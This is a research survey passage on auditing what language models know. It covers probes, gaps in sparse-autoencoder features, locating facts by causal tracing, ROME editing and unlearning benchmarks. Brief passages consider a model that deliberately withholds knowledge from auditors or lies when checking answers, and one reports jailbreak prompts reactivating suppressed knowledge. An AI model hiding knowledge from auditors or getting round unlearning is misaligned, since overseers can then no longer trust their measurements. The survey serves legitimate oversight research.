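This worked because the researchers had trained the probe before the answers deteriorated. KEEN's training labels come from the model's own answers, and a refusal counts as a failure, just like a wrong answer. If a developer trained a model to decline all questions about toxins, and an auditor then trained a KEEN probe on that model, every toxin in the training set would be labelled 0, whatever the model knew about it. The probe would learn to give toxins low scores.

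Gottesman and Geva found that scores fall as a model hedges on a larger share of the questions about an entity. They reasonably count this in KEEN's favour, since an honest model should hedge more when it knows less. But if a model withholds what it knows, the same pattern could mislead an auditor into thinking it knows less than it does. Training the probe on an earlier version of the model or leaving the withheld topics out of the probe's training set might help, but the researchers did not test either on a model that deliberately withholds answers.

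### Knowledge that answers do not show

A different kind of probe avoids part of this problem by judging whether a proposed answer is correct, instead of predicting whether the model will give a correct one. Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe picked out the maker of the Volvo B58, built a definition of knowledge on this idea. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones, and let $S$ be any method that uses the model to score answers. The model's knowledge, as measured by $S$, is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

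$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The bus question had two correct and four wrong answers, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of writing it ordered three of the pairs correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

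Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring method external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, and internal if it can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by more than chance would explain. They tried three external methods:

- the probability of the answer;
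- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- the probability that the model, when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct, would say yes. They call this P(True).

They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. These questions are hard to answer by guessing and usually have one clear answer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade them all.

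The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. P(True) was always the best external method, and the probe beat it by an average of 40% in relative terms. For example, if P(True) ordered 50% of the pairs correctly, a typical probe would order 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. An auditor could therefore uncover some unexpressed knowledge just by asking a model to check proposed answers, although a model that withholds answers might also lie when checking them.

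The choice of training examples also matters. If a probe learns from a model's ordinary answers, most of the right ones will come from questions whose answers the model knows, and most of the wrong ones from questions whose answers it doesn't. The probe could then do well by detecting whether the model knows the answer, without learning to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by training mainly on questions the model had answered correctly and pairing each correct answer with a wrong one also sampled from the model. They did not check how much difference this made.

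Hidden knowledge can be hard for a user to exploit. The models' standard answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to the samples wherever it was missing, but a user could do this only if they already knew the answer.

### Does the probe find the model's knowledge or add its own?

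The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure we compare the probe with. The first version of Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues' paper, *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), reported that a direction in activation space, built from just 50 labelled examples, chose correct answers on factual benchmarks up to 32 percentage points more often than the model's own probabilities did. That version compared the direction only with the probability of the answer's wording, which was consistently weaker than P(True) in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. The revised version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reverses the original conclusion for knowledge questions.

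*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations improve error detection beyond a combination of several signals from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding the activations raised the AUROC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a fixed knowledge base, the gain was at most 0.004. The identifier alone predicted Qwen's errors on that task with an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe could have scored well while adding almost nothing.

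A probe may also correctly predict a fact that the model never learned. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), linear models trained on activations often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, especially for less common statistics. A few dozen labelled examples were enough, and the result held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model. But a linear model could estimate a region's average income well from information in the activations about its location and main industries, even if the language model had never seen the figure. This is less of a worry for arbitrary facts, such as who married whom, which is partly why Gekhman and colleagues' choice of questions strengthens their evidence.

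### Facts that models hold but fail to recall

Changing the question brings out some of the knowledge a model did not express at first. Calderon and colleagues found that models could complete many Wikipedia passages but not answer plain questions about the same facts. They suggest that what looks like hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model can recall only in certain contexts.

Models had the most difficulty recalling rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it held, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Reversing the question also made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it held in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversal did not cause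 this difficulty when the models could choose the answer from a list, so they had learned the connection in both directions.

When models built for reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they held but had failed to recall, and only 5–20% of those they had not been able to supply even from the passage. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve a fact, and less often lets it deduce or guess one. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, reasoning reduced the share of facts that they held but could not recall from at least a quarter to 11–12%.

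Direct questioning missed about 37% of the rare facts that Gemini 3 Pro held when reasoning was off, and about 17% when it was on. An auditor who accepted one correct answer, rather than the four this test required, would miss fewer. Even so, a test without reasoning will understate what a current model knows, especially about obscure facts, and most hazardous details are likely to be obscure. Supplying the original passage helps further, but the method still relies on the model's cooperation, because a model that refuses to answer a question can also refuse to complete a text.

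### Checking probes against the training data

A model's training data can help test whether a probe detects which entities the model has encountered. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) trained probes on Pythia models to tell real names from similar-sounding invented ones. They checked a sample of both against the Pile, the public text collection the models were trained on. Depending on the type of fact, the typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the main training portion, and the typical invented name no more than twice. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.9. Refusals could not distort the labels, because the labels did not come from the models' answers. But the probes detect exposure to a name, which is closer to recognition than to an amount of knowledge, and the comparison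 leaves out obscure entities that appear only occasionally in the training data.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on individual facts, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are also public. A linear probe scored 84% on facts about rare entities, which appeared exactly once in the training text, while the models answered only 54% of the questions correctly. The gap narrowed in larger models, and it is probably smaller than those two numbers suggest because the scores have different baselines. On questions about events after the models' training, probe scores fell as low as 49%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to about 33%.

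The questions about later events check for false alarms, since the models could not have learned the answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probe scored about 51% on them in the largest model, which is near chance, as it should be. But it scored 61–64% in the smallest model, and it reached 70% on one set in the largest when the prompt included five examples. Ye and colleagues had also removed any question that a model answered correctly in an open-ended test, so the remaining questions were unusually hard. A probe score somewhat above chance is therefore weak evidence that a model ever saw a particular fact.

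Researchers can repeat such checks for named entities using *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models released with training text in which every mention of an entity is marked. Outside auditors rarely have anything comparable for commercial models. The developers have the training data, and could measure how often their probes miss facts it contains and how often the probes respond to facts it doesn't contain.

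## Does a missing feature mean missing knowledge?

Like probes, SAEs can miss what a model knows. A model may know about an entity even if an auditor searches the SAE's dictionary and finds no feature for it. In a test on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues showed how often this can happen.

### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt ending with the name of a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and found the five features most active on the last token. They had Sonnet write an explanation of what each feature responded to. A human judge then decided whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation about mid-20th century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while one about mid-20th century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would just pass.

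When asked, Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in their largest dictionary. London has 32 boroughs, so an auditor who took a missing feature to mean missing knowledge would have wrongly declared about 13 of them unknown to the model. With a miss rate of 40%, a missing feature is weak evidence of missing knowledge. An auditor who began 95% sure that the model knew a borough should still be 88% sure after finding no feature for it.

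Some of the 13 may have had a feature that the search missed, since it examined only five of the features active on each name, in a single layer. A vague explanation could also have led the judge to reject a real borough feature. But an auditor would have to rely on a similar search, so in practice a missed feature is as bad as an absent one.

### Rare concepts are the likeliest to lack a feature

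Templeton and colleagues also looked at what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing single-word names with few other meanings, and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. The other categories showed a similar pattern.

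How rare a concept could be and still have a feature depended on the number of live features. Many features in a large SAE are dead, which here means that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. If $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of remaining features, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}.$$

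| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Even chance of a feature for a concept seen about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but it covered concepts only about 11 times rarer. Templeton and colleagues estimate that covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take on the order of a billion live features, about 85 times as many as their largest dictionary had. This estimate extrapolates a long way from three dictionaries for one layer of one model. The count of live features may also omit features for some very rare concepts, because a working feature for something seen once in a billion tokens would almost certainly be inactive throughout a sample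 of 10 million tokens.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple explanation for the link with frequency. Suppose that concept $i$ is present in a share $p_i$ of activations. Without a feature for it, the SAE incurs an error of 1 whenever the concept appears. With one, it incurs only a small penalty $\lambda$ for using the feature. Adding the feature therefore improves the average score by

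$$p_i(1-\lambda).$$

An SAE with room for $N$ features does best by learning the $N$ most common concepts. Learning a concept present in one token in a thousand improves its objective a million times as much as learning one present in one token in a billion. This benefit doesn't depend on how much the model knows about the concept or how dangerous the concept is.

Giving an SAE more features may not be enough, either. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations, giving each one exactly as many features as there were components to find. The best type of SAE found 99.9% of the components when all were equally common, but only 43% when some were much more common than others.

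The entities that most interest an auditor are often rare. Encyclopedias and newspapers often mention famous pathogens, but a specialised substance or an obscure strain may appear in only a few technical papers. Ye and colleagues' tests on facts that appeared only once in the training text suggest that a language model can learn something from very few mentions. An SAE, however, usually trains on far less text than the model does. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs for real language models on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on that much text would have about a 60% chance of never encountering a name that appears, on average, once per billion tokens.

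For rare names, a missing feature is almost no evidence that the model doesn't know the entity, because an auditor would expect the feature to be missing either way. If 95% of the known entities at some frequency had no feature, an auditor who was 50% sure that the model knew an entity that rare would still be 49% sure after finding no feature for it.

### Feature absorption

Rarity doesn't explain every gap. An SAE may have a feature for a concept, but the feature may not activate on some common words to which the concept clearly applies. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and studied it with spelling, where there is no doubt about which words a feature should respond to.

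In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that began with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A second feature, specific to "short", was active instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

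To check that the model was using this information, the researchers switched off the "short" feature. This affected the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other feature. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction beforehand, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. So the model did represent the fact that "short" begins with S, but an auditor watching the "starts with S" feature would have missed it.

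The cause is the penalty on feature activity during SAE training. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short". The activation on "short" contains both, and an SAE can rebuild their sum in two ways:

$$\underbrace{1\cdot u + 1\cdot v}_{\text{two active features}} \;=\; \underbrace{1\cdot (u+v)}_{\text{one active feature}}.$$

Both are exact, but the one on the right uses fewer features, so training favours it. The SAE can use fewer because "short" always starts with S. In a toy version with four concepts, Chanin and colleagues' SAE learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a broader one, the SAE absorbed the broader concept into the narrower one's feature.

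Entities fall into the same kind of hierarchy. Every penguin is a bird, so an SAE with a "penguin" feature may also have a "bird" feature that is inactive on penguins. Searching by category may therefore miss the best-known members, because they are common enough to have features of their own. The known-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found could have similar gaps, since every famous name is also a known entity.

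Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to remove it. Newer designs reduce absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the measurement from spelling to ten families of concepts in GPT-2. A design that groups features had an average absorption rate of 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for the best conventional SAE.

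An inactive feature does sometimes reflect a limit of the model. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined the groups of tokens that SAEs associate with each letter. Some tokens fell outside their letter's group even though no other feature had absorbed them, and the model encoded their first letter only weakly. In 55% of cases, the group included nearly all the tokens starting with the letter but was 2.7 times too large, and it captured something closer to "the letter near the start". An auditor who sees only that a feature is inactive can't tell whether another feature has absorbed the concept, the feature's label is slightly wrong, or the model's knowledge is weak.

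### Does every concept have a feature?

When researchers haven't found a feature for something a model knows, the model may still have one. In an essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah writes that his team had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. He estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. This suggests that there are at least a hundred times as many features as the team had found, assuming the model has a feature for each place. Olah compares these unseen features to dark matter and thinks the rarest may be impossible to find without a major advance in method.

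His estimate depends on each coffee shop having its own feature. But a model could identify an entity by combining general features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could specify with the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Just 70 features, 20 for regions and 50 for kinds of place, could distinguish up to 1,000 entities. A model might represent one of the 13 missing boroughs through features for London, local government and the east side of a city. Each of these features would also be active on many other places, so none would have satisfied the judge. An auditor could still look for the combination, but would have to know which features to combine.

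Some knowledge may not divide into separate features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* suggests that a model might represent midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday on a continuous scale. Researchers call this kind of structure a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues worry that an SAE could keep reducing its error by devoting more and more features to a common manifold instead of using them for rare concepts. In one of their simulations, a single manifold took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million of them discovered only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. On some of their artificial manifolds, extra features soon stopped helping, so an SAE would reduce its error more by using them for rarer concepts.

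A model may also work out an answer only when someone asks. If it has some sense of where Camden and Hackney are, it can say that Camden is further west without a feature for that fact. No model could have a feature for every such comparison, so a correct answer need not imply a hidden feature. This argument is weaker for arbitrary facts, such as who founded a particular coffee shop, because the model cannot derive them and must store them somewhere. Even then, the information could be in the weights without producing a dedicated feature when the model reads the shop's name.

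Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a definite set of features to find. They assume that a model builds every activation by adding up a few elements from a fixed collection, that these elements can be identified from their sum, and that the elements occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that any smaller collection that describes the same activations exactly must use at least twice as many elements for some inputs. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that real models meet these assumptions.

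To test the theory, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE, which would be unlikely if SAEs divided up the activations arbitrarily. This is good evidence that many common features are more than accidents of training, but much weaker evidence that every obscure entity has a feature.

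Their own guarantee for finding features also favours common concepts. An SAE with $m$ features is sure to recover a concept only if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where the concepts are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. The concept must therefore be common compared with everything beyond the $m$ most common concepts put together. If frequencies fall with the square of a concept's rank, the guaranteed number grows only with $\sqrt{m}$, so a million features would guarantee something like the thousand most common concepts. SAEs recovered many more than the guaranteed number in Peng and colleagues' simulations, but the guarantee offers no comfort about the rare ones.

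*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that SAEs don't in general recover all of a model's true features. When many features share the same dimensions, the SAE underestimates them, and some disappear completely. So even if a model has a separate feature for an entity, as Olah supposes, an SAE might not find it.

### Bigger and more specialised dictionaries

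Larger SAEs capture more concepts. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one "San Francisco" feature, the next had two, and the largest had eleven, which covered more specific subjects. Peng and colleagues measured how well individual features picked out cities and species, and the broader categories they belonged to. At every level, average performance was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features.

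They also found that lost general features can return. As the dictionary grew, the best feature for words beginning with "a" got worse, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features largely caused it. This result is more hopeful than Chanin and colleagues' conclusion, but it comes from embedding models and may not hold for models that write text.

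Computation limits how far this approach can go. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to train the SAE on text about the subject of the audit, so that rare names become common in its training data. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general SAE for a Gemma model and a small sample of physics writing. They used the sample to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web collection, and continued training the SAE on it. They then checked how many physics terms, from common to rare, had at least one feature that promoted them in the model's output. The specialised SAE covered a significantly larger share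 of the rare terms than one that had continued training on general text.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a training objective that gives more weight to the examples an SAE reconstructs worst. This improved coverage of rare concepts but made individual features less precise. The tradeoff makes sense for an auditor who wants to rule knowledge out, because missing a concept is then a worse error than having imprecise features.

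O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models using only medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). These explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance on medical text than general SAEs of the same size. They also had specific clinical features, including one for infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features its domain requires. The variance figures don't establish this, because an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the components, as Korznikov and colleagues found.

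Specialised training also makes a positive result harder to interpret. If a name appears thousands of times in an SAE's training data, the SAE may learn a feature for it even if the model knows nothing else about the entity, just as Heap and colleagues' SAEs learned features for single words in networks with random weights. A specialised SAE may miss fewer names, but its features would still need testing on entities known to be unfamiliar to the model.

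### Measuring what a dictionary leaves out

Better coverage figures would help settle how much a larger dictionary gains, but they are easy to inflate. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches a given concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) showed that, on image models, an untrained SAE's score for matching human concepts rose steadily as the SAE grew from 128 to 4,096 features. A fair test must therefore compare a trained dictionary with an untrained one of the same size.

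*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made that comparison for a model of satellite data. It counted how many of 159 categories at least one feature could detect with an AUROC of at least 0.60, a low bar. A trained SAE covered 140 categories and an untrained dictionary of the same size and sparsity covered 120, so training accounted for only a small part of the total. With a stricter threshold of 0.65, the gap widened from 20 categories to 28 (116 against 88).

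There is no agreed list of a language model's concepts for measuring a dictionary's coverage. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers could infer one in principle, but only if the dictionary were about as large as the true number of concepts and its features were specific enough for people to check. Both conditions are hard to verify. An auditor can instead test a list of entities that the model demonstrably knows, as Templeton and colleagues did with the boroughs, and use the share without features as a miss rate. These entities would have to be about as rare as the audit's real target, or the miss rate would be too low.

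Rare entities are also hard to test in natural text. Anthropic's researchers searched 160,000 short passages to measure how reliably four features responded to their subjects, but found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure its feature. Most entities on an auditor's list would be much rarer than the bridge.

When a search finds no feature for an entity, the activations may still contain information about it. In the satellite study, the original embeddings covered 151 of the 159 categories, more than any of the SAEs trained on them. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling tests, no SAE feature performed as well as a linear probe trained on the full activations. An auditor who finds no feature for an entity should therefore try a probe before concluding that the model doesn't know about it.

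## Can facts about an entity be located in a model, and does editing that place remove them?

Auditors use features and probes to read a model's activations, which depend on the texts they choose to give it. If a fact about an entity sat in one known part of the weights, an auditor could inspect that part directly, and a developer could edit that part to remove the fact. Researchers have tried both inspecting weights for facts and editing weights to remove them.

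### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The standard account of how the two recall a fact comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each, they used about 1,200 unfinished sentences that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple".

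"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" describes three steps by which a model recalls a fact about an entity. First, MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject to the activation on the last token of its name. Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the sentence. Finally, attention heads in later layers use the relation to pick out the right attribute from the name's activation and carry it to the position where the answer begins.

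Geva and colleagues converted a name's activation into words to see what it contained. In its last step, a model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, and the same multiplication works on activations from earlier layers. For "Iron Man", layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The researchers took the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each subject and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. On the last token of the name, this share rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. The average of the vectors the model starts from gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J, so most of this information must come from the layers in between.

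They tested the other two steps by blocking the last token of the sentence from attending to earlier tokens, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, but in earlier layers, so the researchers concluded that the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does.

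On this account, an auditor might learn something from a name alone, as Gottesman and Geva's probe does, because the model gathers many attributes of an entity before it processes the question about it. But the account doesn't cover every case, since Geva and colleagues saw the final extraction step in about 70% of predictions. The attention heads involved often had links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so some factual knowledge may lie outside the MLPs.

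The last token of the name isn't always the best place to look, either. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that when a name is a single token, the token right after it plays a larger part in recall in all the models tested. This may be because a one-token name gives the model too few positions on which to build up the information.

### Causal tracing and ROME

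A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had tried to find where a model stores individual facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model completes the sentence normally with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the name, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely. They then repeat the noisy run but put back one activation from the first run, at token $i$ and layer $\ell$. The effect of that activation is

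$$\text{effect}(i,\ell) = P_{\text{restored}(i,\ell)}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, on the last token of the name at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions on that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers inferred that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject, and conjectured that any of these layers could hold any given fact.

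To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key $k_*$ that represents the name and a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

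Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the memory now returns the new value. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to the memory's other entries as small as possible. On 10,000 test facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit.

ROME shows that changing one matrix can alter a model's output about an entity. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored. But ROME writes a new association, which could override the old one even if the old one were stored elsewhere.

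### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing finds the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one, they measured the tracing effect at every layer, and then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

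$$\text{edit success} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Editing methods usually change layers 4–9 of GPT-J. Tracing located many facts in other layers, such as 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average success of 99%. Edits at that layer did slightly worse on facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

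| What the researchers used to predict edit success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect at the edited layer | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures may slightly understate how useful tracing is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, one of which was to erase a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

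Hase and colleagues' explanation, which they offer as a hypothesis, is that many layers could store a fact and some of them happen to do so. Each layer adds its contribution to a running total, so an edit in one layer can override what several others have added. Causal tracing would then show where information about a fact passes through the model, which need not be where a developer can best change the answer. The experiments used short English sentences and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that larger models may behave differently.

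Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. They studied a case in which successful edits seemed to show where a model encoded this behaviour, and found that the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. They conclude that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

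If an edit overrides a fact without removing it, the original answer might still be recoverable. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered 38% of the facts that editing had supposedly deleted from GPT-J, with up to 20 guesses per fact.

### Reading concepts directly from the weights

Causal tracing needs a sentence for the model to process. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for knowledge in the weights themselves. The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

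$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j,$$

where the vectors $v_j$ are part of the weights and the numbers $m_j$ depend on the text. Multiplying a vector $v_j$ by the model's vocabulary matrix gives every token a score, as Geva and colleagues did with activations. The highest-scoring tokens sometimes point clearly to one subject. For one vector in layer 20 of Llama 2 7B, they included "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand". Hong and colleagues call this a concept vector, in this case for Harry Potter.

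They searched Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, each of which has 352,256 such vectors. They discarded the 30% in each layer that scored lowest on a simple measure, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of each remaining vector expressed a concept, and reviewed the highest-rated ones by hand. This left 130 candidates in Llama and 245 in OLMo.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether each vector affected the model's answers, since a list of suggestive tokens can't show that. They added random noise to one vector at a time, left the other weights unchanged, and asked the model ten questions about that vector's concept, along with questions about five other concepts. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own concept changed substantially and the other answers stayed similar. About a fifth of the Llama candidates and a quarter of the OLMo candidates failed. The remaining 285 vectors, 105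 in Llama and 180 in OLMo, make up a benchmark called ConceptVectors.

The researchers then applied several unlearning methods to each concept and compared the vector's top 200 tokens before ($T$) and after ($\hat{T}$):

$$\text{token overlap} = \frac{|T \cap \hat{T}|}{|T \cup \hat{T}|}.$$

The table gives results for Llama. Gradient difference, DPO and NPO+KL are fine-tuning methods, which can change any of the model's weights. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many facts. Needle, the researchers' own comparison method, damages only the concept vector. The two right-hand columns show how closely the wording of the model's answers still matched its original answers, with 1 meaning identical.

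| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| NPO+KL | 0.980 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| MEMIT (the version with most effect on answers) | 0.813 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Needle | 0.022 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

An overlap of 0.98 means about 198 of the 200 tokens stayed the same. Fine-tuning changed the model's answers a great deal but barely changed the concept vectors. The results for OLMo were similar (0.96–0.97). Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly suppress knowledge and leave it in the weights.

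Needle wiped out nearly all of the concept vector's top tokens, but it changed the answers about the concept less than fine-tuning did. Hong and colleagues think other weights probably hold information about the concept too. Needle also wasn't very selective. In OLMo, answers about the concept stayed slightly closer to the originals than answers about other concepts did (0.73 against 0.69 on the table's measure), although a second measure of wording showed answers about the concept changing more, as expected. An auditor who finds an intact concept vector therefore has good reason to suspect that the model still has the knowledge, but finding that the vector has been destroyed is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

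For ten concepts in Llama, the researchers also measured how strongly questions about each concept activated its vector ($m_j$). The average was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Two jailbreak prompts raised it to about 3.1 and 2.1 in the unlearned models. The same prompts raised it by about as much in the original model, so the increase isn't specific to unlearning, though it fits the idea that the knowledge was suppressed and could become active again. Asking the questions in a less widely used language lowered the average in all three models.

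Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is limited mainly by including only concepts with a clear vector. They wanted cases where the knowledge was concentrated, easy to find and important to the model's answers, because any good unlearning method should be able to handle those. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how common concepts without such a vector are. Many of the included concepts are famous, such as Netflix and the Olympic Games, and the researchers looked only at MLPs. For an obscure organism, an auditor who found no concept vector would probably learn as little as one who found no SAE feature.

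### Does unlearning have to change the weights that store the facts?

The ConceptVectors results suggest that developers should find and change the weights that hold the knowledge. In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which weights those are. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing in advance where the model would store the facts.

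The researchers used the fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. They first trained a model on the 90% of the data to be kept. Then they taught it the other 10%, the forget set, while allowing only a randomly chosen tenth of its MLP vectors to change, so anything it learned in this stage had to come from changes in that region. Finally, they applied four unlearning methods, either to the same region or to an equally large random region outside it.

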